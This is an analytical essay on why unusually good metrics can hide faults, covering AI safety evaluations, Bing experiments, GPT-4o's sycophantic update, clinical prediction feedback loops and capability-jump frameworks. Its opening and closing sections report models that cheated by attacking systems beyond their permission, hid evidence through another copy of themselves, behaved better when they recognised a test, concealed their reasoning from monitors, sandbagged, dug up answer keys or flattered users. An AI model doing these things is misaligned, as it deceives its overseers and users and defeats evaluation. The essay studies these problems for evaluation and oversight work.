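For a harm metric, a suspiciously good result is a low one. In 2025, METR wrote that it would need to check more carefully for cheating if the blatant cases disappeared. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. In one incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

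Only a few months later, OpenAI reported a very large fall in how often its models made unauthorized attacks in a test. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems during tests, apparently to cheat. OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

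OpenAI presents this as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned, which may well be true, since the company had a strong reason to fix this behaviour after the attack. Several other causes could have contributed to the fall:

- GPT-6 Astra is more capable, so it may have found fewer of the tasks difficult and had less reason to break the rules. Rogero cites research in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions.
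- Training may have taught it to behave well in situations that closely resemble the attack, without changing its behaviour elsewhere.
- It may have recognised the test.

Harder tasks would help to check for the first cause, and unfamiliar situations would help to check for the second. The precision of a 0% rate also depends on the number of trials. After 100 independent trials without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

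Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may change how the model behaves, so a harm metric can fall even if nothing changes in real use. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.1%, although both models behave identically with customers.

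A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability scores. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark before it tried to recover the answer key.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on how the company tested the model, describes an investigation of this kind. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors in simulated situations, but it also often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to recognising tests, suppressed them and ran tests again. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, but generally not above the level of earlier models. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the improvement but not all of it. The method is limited because suppressing these patterns may not remove the recognition completely and may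 also disturb other behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. Metagaming is reasoning about how the test or the training works instead of about the task. METR had also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

The way a developer reduces misbehaviour affects how much anyone can trust the lower rate. If training penalises a model whenever a detector catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses, and either would lower the measured rate. Rogero describes experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating but hid their intentions. METR suggests instead using the detector to find flaws in the tests, then fixing them without penalising the model. A detector not used in training also remains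 more useful for checking the result.

If a low rate of misbehaviour counts as evidence that a model is concealing something, no result can count in the model's favour, because a high rate already counts against it. This is less of a problem if a sudden fall only prompts further checks that the model can pass, such as repeating the test with its evaluation awareness suppressed. If misbehaviour stays low in those checks, the improvement is probably real.

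A model can also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make it look safer than it is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes automated monitors for both this and cheating.

Another check uses real customer conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations typical of recent use of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and had the new model write the last reply in each. It then labelled the replies automatically to estimate how often they raised safety concerns. The estimate can be too low if the labelling software misses harmful replies. It also covers only single replies in conversations that the older model had shaped, so it may miss problems that build up over a long exchange. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulated deployment,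 based on OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, Codex. Staff can check such a forecast against the rate they observe after release.

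## Deployed systems whose metrics improved while something went wrong

An unusually good test score is often false because the model didn't do the task. With real customers, even a correctly measured metric can rise because the product has got worse.

### Bing's faulty search results

Microsoft tries out most changes to its search engine, Bing, in A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to the current version or the changed one and compare the two groups' behaviour. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% in that group, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

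People searched more because they had not found what they wanted. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked better next to useless results, and those clicks earn Bing money. The bug therefore improved Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search. Both were among Bing's main long-term goals, and many projects had incentives to raise them.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting queries per user into sessions per user multiplied by queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user starts 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, or 20 in total. If the results get worse, the user needs 2.3 queries per session and the total rises by 15% to 23. A short experiment would record only this rise. Some months later, the annoyed user starts only 8 sessions a month, and the total falls to 18.4, which is 8%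 below where it began.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its main measure, since satisfied users come back more often. Neither a rise nor a fall in queries per session is reliably good, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up.

An upper limit on queries or revenue would almost certainly have triggered an alert. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that most changes move user engagement by less than 1%. Bing had a "too good to be true" alert by 2012, and it fired within hours when an engineer tested a new way of displaying ad headlines, an idea that managers had left unused for over six months. Such alerts usually point to a bug, but this gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The published account of the faulty search results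 does not mention whether the alert caught them, but an alert that fires at 12% should also fire at 30%.

Staff could not have used the alert alone to distinguish the bug from the headline change, which was the best revenue idea in Bing's history. They had to look at other metrics, which showed that the headline change had not hurt the main measures of user experience.

Another Bing result came from a measurement fault. Engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. This slowed the site slightly, yet users seemed to click more. The delay had given browsers more time to report each click, so fewer clicks went missing from the count. If a site used to lose 5 clicks in every 100 and now loses 2, recorded clicks rise by about 3% even though nobody clicks more.

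### Twyman's law

Data analysts have a maxim for such results, Twyman's law: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." It applies to striking results, good or bad. William Anthony Twyman measured radio and television audiences in Britain and apparently never wrote the law down, according to *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020).

Past results show which changes are unusually large. Kohavi's slides, *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, report that changes in sessions per user had a standard deviation of 0.25% across thousands of Bing experiments. An apparent rise of 2% is eight standard deviations from zero, so Kohavi would look for an error before accepting the result.

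Small samples are another reason to doubt a good result. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) examines a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old version of a web page became customers, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to a new version. The publisher reported a gain of 337%. The result was statistically significant, which many people wrongly take to mean that it is probably true.

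In 1,000 such tests, only about 330 of the new pages would really work better, even on a generous assumption. With so few visitors, each test has only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement, so about 10 of those 330 would show a significant gain. The other 670 pages make no difference, but about 17 of them (2.5%) would show a significant gain by luck. About 63% of the significant gains would therefore be false.

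Striking results are sometimes true. In 2013, Bing tested slightly darker text colours and found that users completed more searches successfully, and faster. Designers doubted the result because the change was barely visible. Bing repeated the test with 32 million users and got similar results, which implied more than $10 million a year in extra revenue.

Twyman's law depends on large real gains being rarer than errors. They are rarer on a mature website, where most changes do little, but a company that replaces its AI model with a much better one should expect some large gains. The sample from the coding assistant's 93% week already rules out chance, so repeating the measurement with the same software would only reproduce any fault in that software.

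### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

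OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to rate the model's replies, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

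The weight given to user approval can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6, but at 40% the flattering reply does, 7.2 to 6.8.

Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, add that these users were also more likely to return each day. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it and Anthropic had developed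 a test for it in 2022. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

An upper limit on the metrics then in use would probably not have prevented the release. OpenAI described the results as good rather than extraordinary and gave no figures for the rise. The update was the best of a handful of candidates. If a company tests five equally good versions, the winner will score on average about 1.2 standard errors above its true value by luck alone. Staff therefore expect the winner to look good, and a limit set three standard errors above the baseline would usually not trigger an alert.

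Even if an alert had fired, the natural next step would have been to read the model's replies, and OpenAI's expert testers had already done that and raised concerns. A direct measure of sycophancy, such as how often the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong, would have been more useful. If the update had raised that rate from a normal 10% to 25%, an ordinary alert on bad results would have caught it.

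OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. Other changes include giving hands-on testing more weight, offering some users an optional early trial and announcing small updates more fully. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

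Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that updates earlier in the year had increased usage. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases can't establish how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. In research by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already struggling may also use a chatbot more.

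An upper limit on average usage could easily miss such a group. If users send an average of 20 messages a day and 0.15% of them go from 20 to 200, the average rises by only 1.4%. An alert on the number of people sending more than 150 messages a day would be much more sensitive.

In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 its default model. According to four employees, by October the head of ChatGPT was warning all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users stayed loyal to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that 100,000 people still used it every day. An alert that fires only when engagement falls would flag a safer model if users found it cold, but would miss a flattering model that users enjoyed.

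### Predictions that change the outcome

Another problem with clinical prediction models is that doctors act on the predictions and so change the outcomes that staff later use to score the model. Researchers call this performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can arrange early follow-up appointments for patients at high risk.

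Successful treatment can make a model that predicts hospital readmissions look worse. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would return without extra care, and follow-up appointments prevent 30 of those returns. Only 20 flagged patients come back, so the share of correct warnings drops from 50% to 20%, although the model is as good as before. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect on a published model that uses health records, and found that measured performance fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and effective. A one-sided alert would fire on this drop, and the hospital might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

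Measured performance can also rise without any change in the model. Suppose the model rates 1,000 patients as low risk and 100 of them would return, so 90% of these ratings are correct. Doctors then arrange follow-up for the 200 patients who worry them most, including 60 of the 100. If staff score the model only on the 800 patients without follow-up, 40 return and measured accuracy rises to 95%. This rise does no harm in itself, but it could hide a later decline in the model.

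In other cases the metric rises because patients are harmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only the patients whom a model predicts will survive longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

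The figures below are invented for 200 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. The model always predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive for six months and that those with fast-growing tumours will not. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for the rest.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
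|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and each of those deaths makes another prediction correct. The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure in medicine. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful policy could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 under ordinary conditions.

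An upper limit might catch this, depending on the number of patients. With 200 patients and a baseline of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a rise of 10 points falls just short of a limit at three standard errors. With 400 patients, the same rise would cross the limit. The hospital could also set an ordinary alert for bad results on survival, which drops from 50% to 40%.

To judge whether the model is helping, staff need to know the direction of the change, whom the hospital treated before, and whether it now treats patients with good forecasts or bad ones. If the same hospital had previously treated nobody and started treating only patients with good forecasts, a rise in the AUC would mean that the treatment was helping them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in the simple setting they study, a model whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and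 after deployment has changed nothing. Completely steady performance could therefore mean that the model isn't useful for decisions.

Retraining can make a harmful prediction permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without the machine these patients die, and when engineers retrain the model on the new records, its prediction falls to 0%. Even if better machines later raised these patients' chances, the hospital would have no new cases to show it.

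These medical examples come from reasoning and simulation, not from records of a deployed AI model. The closest real evidence concerns doctors' forecasts. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 2,391 patients in comas, looked at the 1,431 who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Independent experts believed that 913 of them (64%) had some chance of recovery. Nobody can check these judgments, and the chance may often have been small. But a forecast of death would have looked correct for all 913, and a model trained on such records would learn from those deaths.

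Performance can also look too good because of how a model is scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of a widely used model, reports an AUC of 0.86 when researchers scored the model once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they scored its individual predictions. By the second method, about 24 of every 25 sepsis alerts were false. A hospital that had always used the first method would see a high, steady AUC, and neither an upper nor a lower limit would trigger a monitoring alert.

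Feng and colleagues propose correcting for the effect of treatment. In one design, the hospital assigns follow-up partly at random, with known probabilities. If flagged patients have a 20% chance of going without follow-up, each one who does counts five times in the estimate of outcomes without follow-up. In their simulations, monitoring without a correction was sometimes the first to detect a real decline and sometimes among the last. Under the random design, some high-risk patients miss a follow-up that might help them. Hospitals can avoid this by estimating the probabilities from doctors' ordinary choices, but the estimate is biased if doctors act on information missing from the records.

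### How often a good result is harmless

The GPT-4o update and the collapse of Barings are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often an unexamined good result is harmless. To learn that, someone would have to count all the unusually good results and find the cause of each.

Bing comes closest to having such a count. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu) says that Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year and finds a simple change as valuable as the new headlines only once every few years. Suppose that means one in 30,000 experiments. If bugs produce an equally large false gain in one experiment in 1,000, there will be 30 false gains for every real one, and about 97% of alerts on gains this large will be false. If bugs do so in only one experiment in 30,000, half the alerts will be real. Kohavi and Thomke say that such alerts usually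 signal a bug, but give no percentage.

Even a complete count of alerts would miss faults that produce only ordinary-looking results, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update. Finding those faults would also require reviewing a random sample of ordinary results.

Investigations also take staff time, and each of the puzzling Bing results in the 2012 paper took several people weeks or months to explain. Kohavi and colleagues considered the effort worthwhile because reversing one wrong decision could pay for a team of analysts. A single experiment at Bing can change annual revenue by millions of dollars, but a small company running one model may not be able to justify the same work for every week of good results.

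## Capability jumps in deployed models and the rules meant to catch them

When staff investigate a surprisingly good result, they sometimes find that the system really can do more than before. The gain is welcome, but nobody has yet tested what else the system can now do. A coding assistant that repairs more programs, for example, may also be better at finding flaws to attack. Developers' safety policies and an EU code contain rules for such gains, but most of these rules depend on the developer noticing the gain first.

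### How a deployed system gains ability

The simplest way to produce a capability jump in a deployed system is to replace its model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 points on an index that combines several tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, has 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside that range, has 30 and came out more than seven months earlier. If a business switched from 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon, its model's score would rise 23 points in a single day, even if Google's progress had been smooth.

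A developer can also train an existing model further. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems by rewarding good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

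Other gains need no training. Suppose the coding assistant writes each program only once and passes 80% of its tasks. Its operator then adds a tool that lets it run each program, read the error messages and try again. If it repairs 65% of its failures this way, the pass rate rises to 80% + 0.65 × 20% = 93% with the same model. Improving other software around the model, such as by adding a program that finds the relevant files before the model starts, can have a similar effect.

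Relaxing a safeguard can raise a score too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, so the published score combines results from both models. If Fable 5 would have solved 65% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 40%, removing the safeguard would raise the overall success rate by 2 percentage points.

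### More computation for each task

An operator can also let a model work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much difference this makes. Earlier tests had usually given each model a fixed budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI raised the budget in steps and recorded the score at each step.

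Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of them only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that longer runs help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

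In earlier tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cybersecurity tasks. If the coding assistant gained 3 points per doubling, raising its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (4.3 doublings) would lift its success rate from 80% to 93%. An operator would have caused the whole gain by changing one setting to reduce customer complaints.

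AISI also calculated each model's time horizon, here the length of cybersecurity task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, it was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so progress looked faster at that budget. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A time horizon that doubled every five months at the small budget would double about every three months at the large one.

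An evaluator who gives a newer model a larger computation budget than its predecessor may therefore mistake the effect of the budget for a jump in ability. Keeping the budget small avoids that error but can hide a real jump. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against computation. This requires more computation, and the institute has not yet established how well results from small-budget runs predict those from large-budget runs.

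### Measuring a jump against a trend

An evaluator needs a forecast to decide whether a gain is surprising. The usual method is to fit a line to the scores of past models, extend it to the date of the new one, and calculate a range in which the new score should fall. A score above that range counts as a jump unless cheating or a broken test inflated it.

For a straight line, the range is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S).

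Here s is the typical distance of past scores from the line, n is the number of past models, x is the new model's date and x̄ is the average date of the past models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each past model's date and x̄. The multiplier t depends on n and on how often the evaluator will tolerate a false alarm.

Suppose a developer has released eight models at three-month intervals, and their scores typically lie 2 points from the trend line. For a 95% range, t is 2.45. The next model, three months later, should score within 6.2 points of the forecast. If the developer waits a year instead, the range widens to 7.7 points on each side, because an error in the slope shifts the forecast more the further ahead it goes.

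In a real example published by Anthropic, the company combined many tests into one index and fitted a line through eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered normal, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. That 5.8 would not count as a jump if the typical distance from the line were 2 points, as in the invented example, but if it were 1 point, the range would be only 3.1 points and Mythos Preview would be far outside it. Eight models are too few to judge this reliably.

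Indices of this kind need a statistical method because nobody runs every test on every model. The study notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method places models and tests on one scale, so a model that solves most of a hard test gets a high score even if nobody ran it on the easy ones. The scores are still uncertain. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

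The choice of trend line also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past scores and compares how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examined show strong evidence that progress has sped up, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second 5.9. A model with five times the horizon of the previous year's best would therefore count as a jump under the first estimate but fall slightly short of the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions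 or the start of a new trend.

A surprising score should stay out of the forecast until somebody knows what caused it. If the developer in the example adds a score 6 points above the line and refits it, the next forecast rises by 2.7 points. A second unexplained jump would then look much smaller than it was.

Another dispute is whether to compare a model with its developer's trend or the industry's. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the industry's best scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's did. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was belatedly getting the same gain from reinforcement learning, while others credit AI tools that help with research. A model can therefore be a jump for its developer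 but ordinary for the industry, and the two comparisons suggest different causes.

Even a perfect forecast would leave the size of a jump open to argument. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. A rise from 45% to 55% and one from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, but the first cuts failures by less than a fifth and the second by two-thirds. Measured in log-odds of success, the second gain is three times as large. Lewis's argument weakens claims about how big a jump was, but it matters less for a simple alert, which only has to prompt someone to look.

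### How a fixed baseline ages

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, shows how quickly a baseline can become outdated. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's article that month, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The later score is for a revised version of the tier, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

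Suppose a developer had kept 5% as its baseline, with 50 problems in the test and limits three standard errors away. The upper limit would be about 14%. Every strong new model would exceed it, and staff would soon ignore the alert. The lower limit would be below zero and could never fire, so a fault that cut a model's score from 97% to 20% would go unnoticed. Updating the baseline to 97.6% would restore the lower alert but leave almost no room above the baseline for an upper one, so the developer would need a harder test.

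Results on the Remote Labor Index have gone out of date almost as fast. The benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. A table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

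A company that sells such work might set its baseline at 21% while using Opus 5.5. If it checks 200 projects at a time and sets limits three standard errors from the baseline, those limits are about 12% and 30%. It then switches to Fable 5.2, and the success rate rises to 41%. If nobody resets the baseline, a later fault could cut the rate to 25%, and the result would still fall within the old limits.

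### Two developers that watch the trend

Google DeepMind compares its models with a capability trend partly to find out whether AI is speeding up AI development. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and adds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

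A few weeks later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the gains of the Gemini 4 models. Both accounts can be true, since AI might contribute a great deal without changing the overall pace, and three more Gemini 4 models had appeared since Argon. But they would lead to different responses. If extra computing power caused the rise, the next one depends on the budget, but if AI research tools caused it, each gain may help produce the next. Outsiders do not have the data to tell which explanation is right.

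Before Anthropic published its own trends on 4 December, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and go beyond each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and at 1 in 5 the loss is about 1.6. Because a lower loss is better, Pachocki's limits are alerts for good results.

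Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

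A developer could also get round the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. If developers put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, Kaplan expects a greater risk of models that act against their makers' intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Each of these measures covers something that loss misses, though a developer could also train a model to score low on them.

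Anthropic's chart also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A developer can therefore know about a capability jump before any customer could measure it.

Outside checks on these trends are still limited. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

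### What prompts a new risk assessment

A safety framework is a developer's set of published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk without new protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to carry out a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model, then compare how often they succeed.

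Such a threshold differs from an alert on a jump in capability. A model can become far more capable than its developer expected, which shows that the developer's forecasts are wrong, and still remain below every danger level. It can also pass a danger level, and so need more protection, while improving exactly as expected.

| Rules | What prompts a new assessment | How they apply after release | Who must act |
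|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 | A more capable new model, and the calendar | Regular risk reports | Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an existing one, or a small update with an unexpectedly large gain | New features and updates can prompt a fresh assessment | An internal safety group advises and OpenAI's leaders decide |
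| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A new model, or a later version with important new abilities | Later versions can prompt a fresh assessment | An internal governance body |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Trigger points that the developer sets, or a material change in ability | Continuous monitoring, with updated reports | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

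OpenAI's rule on small updates is the closest of these to an alert on unexpectedly good results, because it depends on whether a gain was unexpected. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for "unexpectedly", so two teams with different forecasts could disagree about whether it applies. Anthropic's 2025 policy was more precise. It required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months' worth of smaller improvements. The second condition covered gradual gains that no single release would reveal.

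Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now includes tracked capability levels, which give an earlier warning than the critical levels that require the strongest protections. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment and protections in proportion to the risk, according to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The Argon report applies tracked levels to weapons and loss of control, but only critical levels to cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the governance body must also approve a written safety case before a model's broad release.

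*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes a good argument for such levels. When a company has only a final threshold, any gap in the evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". Suppose the final threshold is the ability to help with all five stages of making a weapon, and testers have shown that a model can help with four. A company with only that threshold takes no action. With a warning level at three stages, it would already have stepped up its protections or would have to justify not doing so. Fixing the level in advance also stops staff from moving it after they have seen the results.

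The EU's Code of Practice is the most explicit about gains after release. It covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. A developer that follows the Code gives the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include ability gained through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months, even if nothing seems to have changed. The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents begins only after harm.

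Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act also apply to companies that do not sign. The Code also lets each developer set its own trigger points. A developer whose only trigger was a large increase in training compute could miss the coding assistant's jump to 93%, which came from adding one tool.

### Whether tests can reveal a jump in advance

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a step change before it happened. Mowshowitz's earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported that model's release but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model.

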